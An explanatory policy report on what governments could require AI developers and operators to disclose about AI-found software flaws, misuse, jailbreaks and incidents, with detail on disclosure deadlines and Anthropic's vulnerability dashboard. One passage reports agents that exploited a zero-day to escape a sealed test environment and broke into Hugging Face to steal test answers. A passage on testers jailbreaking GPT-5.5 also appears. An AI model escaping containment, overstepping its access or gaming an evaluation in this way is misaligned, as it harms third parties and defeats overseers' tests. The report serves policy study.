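# Disclosure minimums for AI-enabled vulnerabilities and threats: what governments could require from developers and operators

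## What is a disclosure floor, and what would be disclosed?

In most countries, a company whose AI model finds a serious flaw in someone else's software has no general legal duty to tell anyone. It may warn the people who maintain the software, and some of the largest AI companies have published policies saying that they will, but it may also wait or keep the flaw to itself. A disclosure floor would take away part of that choice by setting the minimum that a company must report by law. The company could still disclose more voluntarily.

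Existing laws leave the gap because software security rules mostly bind the company that made the product, and AI laws mainly cover what a model does. Since September 2026 the European Union has required manufacturers to report flaws in their own products once attackers are using them. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on vulnerability policy, described this duty before it took effect. China gives vendors two days to tell a ministry about flaws in their products and forbids researchers to publish details before a fix exists, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Neither reporting duty applies to outsiders who find a flaw. AI laws do apply to the companies that build models. But even for model behaviour, Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous behaviour that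 has not yet caused concrete harm.

Otherwise, disclosure depends on company policy. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in third-party software, including those its AI agents find. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of notifying maintainers as soon as possible and sharing details publicly after 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, or sooner if a fix comes out. These are serious commitments, but each company can change its policy at any time, and neither policy binds anyone else.

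### The basic terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in software that an attacker could use to break its security. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines the term more widely, to include any condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw. A flaw is a zero-day while the software's maker has no fix for it, usually because the maker does not know about it. A patch is changed code that fixes the flaw. The CVE Program assigns many known flaws a CVE identifier so that people can tell when they are discussing the same one.

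Suppose a small shop runs its blog on Ghost, a publishing program. Anthropic's Claude models found that someone without an account could send a Ghost site a specially built request and read whatever was in its database. Anthropic (2026) lists the flaw on a public dashboard as CVE-2026-26980 and rates it critical. The mistake in Ghost's code is the vulnerability, and that request is the exploit. The shop remains exposed until somebody installs the patch. Such mistakes can go unnoticed for a very long time. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, mentions a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD among the early finds of one Claude model.

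The finder is the person, company or AI system that discovers a flaw. The maintainer, which may be a large company or a single volunteer, is responsible for fixing the software. Sometimes a neutral body called a coordinator passes reports between them. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University.

AI adds two more roles. A developer trains a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. An operator runs a model, or agents built on it, for its own work or for customers. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. The word "deployer" is confusing here because in CERT/CC's *Terms and Definitions* it means whoever has to install the patch. The shop with the blog is a deployer in that sense, even if it has never used an AI model.

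One company can hold several of these roles. When Anthropic uses Claude to search open-source code for vulnerabilities, it is the developer, operator and finder, so it would clearly be the one that has to report. But if a bank uses Claude to search the same code, the bank knows what was found and Anthropic may never see it.

### Four kinds of reportable matter

Debates about disclosure tend to run together four kinds of information. They reach different people first, and different people can do something about them.

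| What a company might report | Who usually knows first | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws a model finds in other people's software | The company running the model | The maintainer, then everyone who must install the patch |
| Misuse of a model by attackers | The developer or operator whose service the attacker uses | That company, other AI companies, the intended victims, the police |
| Ways past a model's own safeguards | An outside tester, a user, or the developer's own testers | The developer, and developers of similar models |
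| Incidents in which a model itself causes harm | The company running the model, or the victim | The same two, and the maintainer of any software the model broke into |

Flaws in other people's software are the most familiar of the four, since security researchers have reported them for decades. But one company can now hold more unreported flaws than before. Anthropic states on its dashboard that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs that they have not yet reported, for lack of capacity. So maintainers can remain unaware of a flaw even when its finder intends to report it.

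Some finders may not intend to disclose the flaws they find. In 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* reported that partners themselves had asked for confidentiality, and that US Representative Josh Gottheimer objected to any contract that stops a company warning others of urgent cyber risks. Anthropic then loosened the terms. Partners may now share what they find "at their own discretion" (Quartz, 2026), so a partner that stays silent does not breach the terms. The security vendor ZeroFox described a hypothetical case in which a partner scans a rival's code, finds critical flaws and keeps them as competitive intelligence,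 perhaps without breaking any clearly written law. ZeroFox sells security services, but its example shows how little a permission to share achieves when the finder gains from silence.

Misuse often involves no new flaw. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 attack in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to break into devices with stolen passwords. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check, so there was nothing for a maintainer to patch. Each AI company could have seen only its own part of the activity. A useful report would have described the attacker's accounts and methods to the other AI companies and the owners of the devices. AI developers publish some of this information voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute (2025) credits Anthropic with regular reports on real cases of misuse and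 how the company detected them.

A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *Policy Pulse* reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to build one that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The bulletin argues that such a jailbreak is a coordination problem, not just one vendor's bug, because every product built on the model inherits it. It may also work on other models. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* notes that flaws in one AI system often turn up in similar ones.

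The process for disclosing ordinary software flaws is poorly suited to jailbreaks. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, says that process lacks precedent for many cases specific to machine learning. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, outsiders who find a jailbreak often have no way to report it or must first sign a sweeping confidentiality agreement. Requiring developers to report jailbreaks would do little unless they also had to accept reports from outsiders.

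*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the best-known incident in which a model itself did the harm, which occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, in a sealed computing environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents used a zero-day vulnerability to escape, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI did not say publicly that the agent was its own until five days later.

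That one event called for several reports. The maintainers of the vulnerable software needed the technical details of the zero-day. Hugging Face needed to know what had attacked it and whether the attack was over. A government would have wanted to know how the agents got out and whether it could happen again. A law that covered only one kind of matter would have produced only one of these reports.

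### Four audiences

The recipients of a report fall into four groups. The maintainer needs early, private access to enough technical detail to reproduce the problem. The government wants to see patterns across companies and to warn hospitals or power firms. The people and businesses at risk, either because they use the software or because an attacker has targeted them, need to know what to do but seldom need to know exactly how the attack works. The public has an interest in judging which companies to trust.

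A report that serves one of these groups can hurt another. CERT/CC warns that telling the public about a vulnerability before a fix exists can give attackers the advantage until one arrives. The EFF, a digital rights group, says publication helps customers choose better and pushes vendors to make repairs, but can also give mediocre attackers information they could not have found alone. Secrecy is also risky because someone else can find the same flaw. Zorz (2026) reported in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic will shorten its deadline for serious bugs to 30 days in 2027 because AI makes such rediscovery more likely. OpenAI has proposed a five-stage plan under which maintainers decide who learns first, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. This protects maintainers' time to work, but a hospital running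 the software has to wait for the maintainer's decision.

Reporting unfixed flaws to government carries risks. A central database of them would be an attractive target for thieves, and a state that runs hacking operations could exploit the flaws itself. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber adviser, wants governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally. The abstract of her article, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, also points to growing tension between offensive and defensive interests in cyberspace.

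The same conflict appears with misuse and jailbreaks. Warning an intended victim lets the victim lock the attacker out, while a public notice also alerts the attacker, who can move to another service. A developer needs the exact wording of a jailbreak to block it, but everyone else is better off not having that wording until the jailbreak is blocked. A duty simply to "disclose" is therefore too vague to be useful, and the law has to specify which facts go to whom and in what order.

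### The six parts of a floor

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title. Information sharing is a continuing exchange that depends on trust. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a defined event, and incident response means containing the damage. A disclosure floor falls under incident reporting, though notice of a software flaw might go to a maintainer instead of an authority. Any such floor has six parts.

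1. **Who must report.** The ten state bills surveyed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) regulate developers. A Senate bill of October 2026 names operators of AI agents as well, though it concerns liability for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. If a floor binds developers alone, the bank that finds a flaw with a rented model owes nobody a report.
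2. **What triggers a report.** The trigger might be a confirmed flaw, a flaw above some level of severity, evidence of an attack, or actual harm. Most triggers in current US state AI laws require injury or damage first, which Arnold and Llerena consider far too late.
3. **The deadline.** This means both the length of the clock and the moment it starts, which for a flaw could be the model's first output or a human's confirmation weeks later. Where fast reporting would get in the way of containing an incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest a bare notice first and a full account afterwards.
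4. **The content.** Most frameworks for AI incidents ask for a timeline, the systems involved and the harm done. Which fields to make compulsory is still an open question in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), since a company may not yet know, for example, how many people an incident has harmed. A report on a software flaw needs other things, such as the affected version and the steps to reproduce the fault.
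5. **The recipient.** The first recipient need not be the last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes systems in which the receiving agency passes summaries to other agencies, to companies or to the public.
6. **Protection and penalties.** A company needs a reason to fear silence more than candour. Some reporting systems allow confidential or anonymised reports, and the California report cites limited immunity from enforcement in aviation. A safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish or sue someone for what a good-faith report reveals, would go further. None of the ten state bills has one for security research done with AI.

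The parts of a disclosure floor depend on one another. A 24-hour reporting deadline is of little use if only mass casualties trigger it, and heavy penalties without protection for companies that report give them good reason not to look for problems.

### The case for and the case against

The case for a floor is that AI companies hold information other people need and cannot get elsewhere. A maintainer cannot fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and an attacker with a comparable model may soon find the same flaw. Arnold and Llerena make a similar argument about incidents, which governments know much less about than the companies do. They also argue that a voluntary system is unfair because a company that volunteers information draws more scrutiny than one that says little. A floor would reduce that disadvantage, and it would add comparatively little work for companies that already follow good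 policies of their own.

The argument against mandatory reporting is that requiring companies to report what they know gives them a reason not to find out. Arnold and Llerena, who favour mandatory reporting, concede that if the duty arises only from a risk assessment, and no law sets a minimum for that assessment, a company does better by skipping it or doing it badly. The problem looks worse for software flaws, because no company has to search other people's code, and one that never uses its model to examine an open-source library has nothing to report about it.

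The Frontier Model Forum also argues that broad triggers would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, and that tight deadlines would produce reports written before anyone understood the event. It adds that companies would share less in a voluntary forum if joining could create a legal duty. The Forum represents firms that a floor would bind, so its preference for narrow rules is unsurprising. But it does not reject mandatory reporting, and a narrow trigger with a two-stage deadline would address much of its concern. The incentive for companies to look less hard for problems is more difficult to remove, because a company that does so leaves no record of what it would have found.

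## How does disclosure work when people find the flaws?

Security researchers had settled on customs for reporting flaws long before AI models could search code well. They mostly concern who learns of a flaw first and how long everyone else has to wait. A disclosure minimum would have to be compatible with these customs, because maintainers already organise their work around them.

### One flaw from discovery to publication

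Suppose a human researcher, instead of Claude, had found the flaw in Ghost that let strangers read a site's database. The researcher would first try the attack on a private copy of Ghost, because trying it on somebody's live blog would expose real data and might break the law.

The next step is a private report to the maintainer. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which advises software makers and online services to publish a policy explaining what researchers may test and where to send their findings. A good report contains a summary of the flaw, an assessment of the damage it could do and a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. If the maker has no such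 policy, the researcher may not know whom to write to. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which requires US federal civilian agencies to publish such policies, describes people who want to report a flaw asking around their own social networks for a contact.

The agencies suggest that the maintainer acknowledge the report within two to three business days. They also want reports kept away from ordinary customer support, where staff might overlook them or leak them by accident. In the next step, triage, someone checks whether the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is, without assuming that customers have switched on every recommended protection. The Ghost flaw would go near the top of the queue because an attacker needs no account to use it.

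Then the maintainer writes a fix and ideally sends it to the researcher to check. The check matters because Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, has seen first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. The joint guidance also asks developers to look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in their code.

Once there is a fix, the flaw needs a CVE identifier. Some software makers are authorized to issue identifiers for their own products. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the coordinator assigns one in cases it handles if no affected maker can or will. The maintainer then publishes an advisory listing the affected versions, the severity, any known attacks and what users should do. The agencies discourage "silent fixes", in which a maker repairs a flaw without mentioning it, because users are less likely to install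 an update if they don't know why it matters.

The full technical details usually come last, to give people time to install the patch. This delay gives limited protection because attackers compare the old code with the new to work out what changed. Project Zero regards a public source code patch as usually equivalent to public disclosure. Ghost's code is open, so attackers can start looking for the flaw as soon as the fix appears, and the shop with the blog has to install the fix before they can exploit it.

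If Ghost's maintainers never answered, the researcher could turn to CERT/CC. According to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC tries to verify the report, decides whether to take the case and then tries to contact the software's maker. It typically shows the researcher and the maker a draft of its public note one or two weeks before publication. In return, the researcher accepts that CERT/CC makes the final decision about what it publishes on its website.

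Two international standards describe how makers should handle reported flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a maker receives reports, communicates with finders and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work of verifying a report, developing and releasing a fix, and following up afterwards. A company can comply with one and fail at the other, for instance by answering every report but fixing nothing. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract says otherwise, and neither obliges a finder to report anything.

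### How long should everyone else wait?

Most of the disagreement has been about timing. Supporters of full disclosure publish everything at once, so users can protect themselves and the maker cannot ignore the problem. Under private disclosure, the finder tells only the maker, who decides whether and when to tell anyone else.

For over a decade before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers worked the second way, leaving the disclosure date to the maker. Project Zero calls this older practice "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", though the term now usually includes policies with a deadline. It reports that many fixes took more than six months and that some flaws were never fixed. Leaving the date to the maker can do harm because attackers may also know of the flaw. Project Zero says they find or buy the same flaws often enough that it cannot assume only the maker and the finder know.

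CERT/CC (2000) set a deadline as a compromise, announcing in October of that year that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a patch existed. Some critics thought this far too slow. Government Technology quoted Alan Paller, of the security training body SANS, as saying that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC answers that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and that a shorter limit would not realistically help. It also worries that if no responsible body will publish flaws, the people who find them will do so themselves to force a fix.

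CERT/CC discloses flaws after 45 days by default, but sooner if attackers are already using the flaw and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. When CERT/CC contacts a maker on a finder's behalf, the 45 days start at its first attempt, so the maker cannot gain time by ignoring the message.

Google Project Zero allows more time. Under its *90+30 policy*, in place since 2021, a maker has 90 days to release a fix, and users then have another 30 to install it before Project Zero publishes the details. Days in the table are counted from when the flaw is reported to the maker.

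| When the fix reaches users | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 |
| Days 91 to 104, with an agreed grace period | Day 120 |
| No fix by day 90 and no grace period | Day 90 |
| Flaw already under attack, fix by day 7 | 30 days after the fix |
| Flaw already under attack, fix in a 3-day grace period | Day 37 |
| Flaw already under attack, no fix by day 7 and no grace period | Day 7 |

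A maker that ships on day 89 therefore gets another month before the details appear, and one that simply misses the deadline gets nothing.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing some facts much earlier. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the maker and the product and gives the date the 90 days run out. It still withholds the technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for the team, wanted to shorten what he calls the "upstream patch gap", the delay before a supplier's fix reaches the products that need it. A chip company may have a fix ready, for example, but phones stay vulnerable until their manufacturers include it in an update. With early notice, manufacturers know to ask the chip company about a fix.

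Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the trial. The obvious worry is that the notice also tells attackers where to look. Willis replies that every complex system has flaws, so learning that one more exists doesn't help attackers. That is convincing for something as large as Windows, but less so for a small library with a few thousand lines of code, because an attacker could search all of it.

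### What a deadline does

A deadline works by making delay expensive for the vendor. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled how long a public body such as CERT/CC should keep a flaw secret and when the software vendor will release a patch. The vendor pays for the patch, but its customers bear much of the loss from attacks, so without a deadline the vendor will usually patch later than would be best for society as a whole.

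As a simplified example, suppose attacks cost customers $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers have found it for themselves, and $50,000 a day if it becomes public without a patch. The vendor loses a fifth as much through complaints and lost sales. While the flaw is secret, the vendor will spend at most $2,000 to finish a patch a day sooner, although each day saved is worth $10,000 to its customers. After publication, it will spend up to $10,000.

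The public body should therefore set the deadline at the point where finishing any sooner would cost the vendor more than $10,000 for each day saved. The vendor then finds it worthwhile to finish exactly on time, and customers avoid the losses of $50,000 a day that would follow publication without a fix. But if the vendor feels only a twentieth of those losses, it will spend at most $2,500 to avoid each day of delay after publication. It then misses the deadline, and customers lose $50,000 a day until the fix is ready.

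Arora and his co-authors conclude that the public body should generally shorten the secret period so that the vendor releases a patch sooner. They also find that more time does not always produce a better patch. The right length depends on the flaw and the vendor, so the model supports setting a deadline much more strongly than it supports a specific one, such as 45 or 90 days.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied records from CERT/CC and the security company SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. If that likelihood stayed constant over time, disclosure would cut an average remaining wait of 50 days to about 20. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors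 were quicker than closed-source ones. The effect is large, but the records are old, and the disclosed flaws were not chosen at random. Vendors might have hurried to fix some of them anyway.

Project Zero's record is consistent with this. By July 2025 it had counted 1,927 flaws since it introduced the grace period in 2015. Makers fixed 1,629 of them, or 85%, within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. It also reports that one maker's response time improved by 40% over seven years. These figures have no comparison group, and few finders have Google's reputation.

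Makers do not always meet the deadline either. About a third of the fixes for flaws that Google Project Zero reported in 2025 took longer than 90 days, according to the public tracker. The three slowest took around 200 days each, and all three were for BigWave, a video component in Google's own Pixel phones.

It is harder to judge how users are affected when a deadline passes without a fix. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers. Its reports typically describe only one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine, and anyone skilled enough to put together the others could probably find a substitute for that one. This is plausible for modern phones and browsers, which have several layers of defence, but it does not apply to the Ghost flaw, where a single request was enough to read the database. Project Zero itself says that some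 attackers wait for published bugs that need little further work. A law that applied Project Zero's 90-day deadline to every kind of software would rely on an argument that fits only some of it.

### One flaw in many products

A person who finds a flaw often has dozens of makers to tell, not just one, because software companies build on the same libraries, chips and technical standards. A flaw in a shared library is present in every product that includes that library, and each maker has to test and ship its own update. If one maker releases its update early, attackers can study the patch and use what they learn against the other makers' customers. The makers therefore need to publish together, which means waiting for the slowest one.

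A single leak ends the secrecy for everyone, so the risk grows with the number of participants. If each independently had a 2% chance of leaking, five would keep the secret about 90% of the time, but fifty would do so only about 36% of the time. Real leaks are not independent and nobody knows the true rate, but CISA and its partners also warn that an embargo, the agreed period of silence, becomes more likely to leak as more parties join, even if none of them intends it.

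Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors from several companies, are the best-known case. Google's Project Zero reported them in June 2017 and kept them secret for 216 days. This was one of only ten extensions it lists among 2,103 cases. The companies had agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, but Google published six days early because press reports and speculation had already begun to reveal the flaws.

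Finders and coordinators disagree about who should see a vulnerability report before it is public. CERT/CC generally shares a report with anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, often including makers whose products turn out to be unaffected, and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure. Google Project Zero by default shares its reports only with the maker responsible for the fix. It says that wider sharing has led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who is included. Wider sharing can give a power company a chance to prepare, but it also gives attackers more people to steal the report from. A government that required notice to "affected parties" would have to choose between the two approaches.

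Even after a flaw becomes public, fixes spread unevenly. Project Zero's tracker lists one flaw in Samsung's image software as fixed on 7 October 2025, but the first phone known to have the fix received it on 28 October. For about half of the fixed flaws, the tracker gives no date when any user's device became safe.

According to *FLARE-AI*, someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several developers' models has to contact each developer separately, and each may want different information. This is because the companies that receive reports do not pass them on by default. Of the 12 reporting systems in the paper's survey, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three let reporters stay anonymous.

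### What the norms leave to choice

Neither these customs nor the law requires the finder to report a flaw. The researcher could forget about the Ghost flaw, keep it for later or sell it to a broker. The July 2026 guidance does not change this, because it is advice for the makers who receive reports and includes no request that finders send them.

The wait also depends on who finds the flaw. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives makers 120 days and allows the company to pass details to its customers before an official patch exists. The same flaw could therefore become public after 45, 90 or 120 days, or after the period Anthropic's policy sets if Claude finds it. A finder can extend or drop its own deadline. The maker can also ignore the deadline, because the finder's only sanction is to publish.

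Finally, a finder and a maker can settle everything between themselves without telling any authority, unless a law such as the EU's requires the maker to report. CISA and its partners offer coordinators as a substitute for a maker's own reporting programme or as an addition to it, and CERT/CC may decline any case. Where no law requires a report, the government may learn of a serious flaw on the same day as everyone else, including attackers.

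## What changes when AI models find the flaws?

The customs for reporting software flaws developed when finding a serious one took a skilled person a lot of work. In early 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the web browser Firefox, and after twenty minutes the model reported a memory flaw in the part that runs JavaScript. By the time three Anthropic researchers had checked the flaw and reported it to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

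Google's Project Zero has had a similar experience. Silvanovich (2026) reports in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Finding flaws has become easy, but people still have to check most of them, tell the right maintainer and release a fix.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic uses the dashboard that lists the Ghost flaw to publish running totals for its own search of open-source software. These are the figures for 2 November 2026.

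| Stage | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw from any Claude model, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Candidates that one of six security firms has tried to reproduce |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real bugs, including duplicates and bugs the maintainer will probably not fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 reports after outside review and 3,225 sent directly by Anthropic |
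| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer has responded |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which Anthropic knows of a fix released after its report |

Reports reach maintainers by two routes, so the stages are not a single sequence. Either an outside firm reproduces a flaw, rates its severity and writes it up, or Anthropic sends the finding directly without that independent check, partly because some maintainers ask for raw findings. Nearly two-thirds of the reports were sent directly, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. Yet Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* states that a human researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed every finding the company sends. Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed some of the direct reports, but the dashboard does not show how many.

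The outside firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates they have not reviewed, because Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also counts a bug as confirmed if someone had already reported it, or if it falls outside what the maintainer considers a security problem. A real bug may also be less serious than the model's rating suggests. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives results for 1,752 candidates that its Claude Mythos Preview model had rated high or critical. Reviewers found that 1,587 were real, but judged only 1,094 to be high or critical.

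The firms have also confirmed 4,147 more flaws than maintainers have received after outside review. Some of these are duplicates or bugs nobody intends to fix. Others are real, unreported flaws that Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to pass on. This one company would therefore have to file thousands more or fewer reports depending on the stage at which a legal duty to report began.

The count of patches is probably too low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic has to search for the change itself. The count also doesn't measure how many users have installed the fix. The dashboard's 733 public identifiers comprise 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. They are no better as a measure of repairs, because one flaw can have both kinds of identifier and either may exist before the patch does.

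The trend is easier to interpret than any single total. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, the reported total grew by about 21 a day and the patched total by about three. The number of reported flaws with no patch known to Anthropic rose from 1,499 to 4,458. The number of candidates grew by roughly 90 a day, although the earlier count may not have covered all the same models.

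The true number of reports was even higher. In November, Anthropic lowered its reported total after finding that many of its reports duplicated its other findings. Some maintainers must have spent time working out that two reports described the same bug.

### Why are there so few patches?

In May Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of patches: most reports were still well within the 90 days that maintainers had to fix them, some fixes were going uncounted, and the people doing the work were overloaded. The first now explains much less, because every flaw reported by 22 May had passed its ninetieth day by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch in November. Duplicates and unannounced fixes may account for part of that, but the unpatched share is still far higher than in Project Zero's record,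 where makers fixed 85% of flaws within 90 days.

Project Zero mostly deals with companies that employ security teams, whereas many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down to give them time to design patches. High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that had been patched, so it would exclude the slowest cases.

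Maintainers were also dealing with what Anthropic calls a deluge of low-quality, AI-generated bug reports from other people. A false report can look convincing, and the maintainer may have to rebuild the supposed attack before dismissing it. Anyone with a chatbot can now produce such a report in a few minutes. If a deadline started whenever a report arrived, it would apply equally to these reports and to carefully checked ones. Silvanovich accepts that software makers can reasonably handle poor reports differently, and says that Project Zero's deadlines are meant for reports of its own standard.

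Some maintainers welcome more reports. Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without first checking whether each crash affected security. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and the project as a whole found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Ben Asher and colleagues relay that the reports were usable because they came with a minimal test that triggers the bug, a detailed proof of concept and a draft patch. Mozilla could sort through the rest itself, but a volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings may not be able to. A rule about how many reports to send, or how much checking to do first, therefore needs to account for the recipient's capacity.

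Companies can move much faster when the code is their own. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks through a product called Claude Security. It attributed the faster pace to companies fixing their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually go through volunteers and a disclosure process. AI can evidently speed up repairs as well as discovery. But a maintainer still has to decide whether a proposed patch removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and Ben Asher and colleagues advise reviewing AI-written patches as carefully as any outsider's.

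The public system for describing known flaws is overloaded too. In April 2026 the US standards agency NIST gave up plans to analyse about 29,000 older entries in its National Vulnerability Database, according to *Policy Pulse*. Submissions had risen by 263% since 2020. AI cannot account for that whole rise, because much of it came before the current models. But security teams that rely on the database to decide what to fix first now have less information.

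### Committing to a secret

Most of the flaws in Anthropic's totals are still secret, so outsiders cannot check them directly, but a ledger on the dashboard offers a partial check. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic writes a document that names the project, describes the flaw and its location, and gives the steps to reproduce it, along with other details. It then puts the document through SHA-3-512, a hash function that turns text of any length into a string of 128 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to recover the text from the string.

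At first, Anthropic publishes only the document's hash and a date. After reporting the flaw, it adds the severity ratings, current status and date of discovery. It names the project and releases the document once the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then hash the document and check the result against the one in the ledger.

If Anthropic had published the string for the Ghost flaw in March and the document in July, a match would show that nobody had changed the document in between. For example, Anthropic could not have made the flaw sound more serious or replaced it with a better one that somebody else had found in the meantime.

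The ledger is less useful as proof of when Anthropic knew something. Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the string. An outsider who wants independent proof needs a copy of the page saved at the time. The ledger makes it hard to alter a finding afterwards, but a company could still leave one out, and the ledger would not show the omission. It had 7,349 entries in November, far fewer than the number of candidates. Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before revealing it, and the public then sees only the string, the date and a note of the withdrawal.

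### Project Glasswing

The dashboard covers Anthropic's search of open-source code. Other organisations have been using the same models on their own systems, and much less of what they found is public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, named eleven partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

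Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits can pay for finding flaws and drafting patches, but they do not pay volunteers to review the patches.

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, by Anthropic's count. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. A partner that finds a flaw in a system only it uses can repair it without warning anyone, but disclosure becomes a serious question when others use the software too.

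The confidentiality terms that Gottheimer objected to restricted that kind of warning. In his letter, reproduced in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Josh Gottheimer's office, 2026), he gives the example of a large hospital that finds a problem in software used by smaller hospitals and cannot tell them. Anthropic disputed his description of the terms as a non-disclosure agreement. A spokesperson said in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) that there had never been a specific non-disclosure agreement for Glasswing, but that the agreements partners signed did contain confidentiality protections.

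The partners wanted secrecy because they were about to hand over sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. A company known to have hundreds of unfixed flaws is an obvious target, at least until it has repaired them. That argument supports withholding technical details for a time, but it is a much weaker reason not to warn another organisation that runs the same vulnerable software.

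In May 2026 Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code. Partners may share these with others, including other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public, if they follow the usual norms of responsible disclosure. Gottheimer welcomed the change and urged other developers to do the same, including OpenAI, which runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

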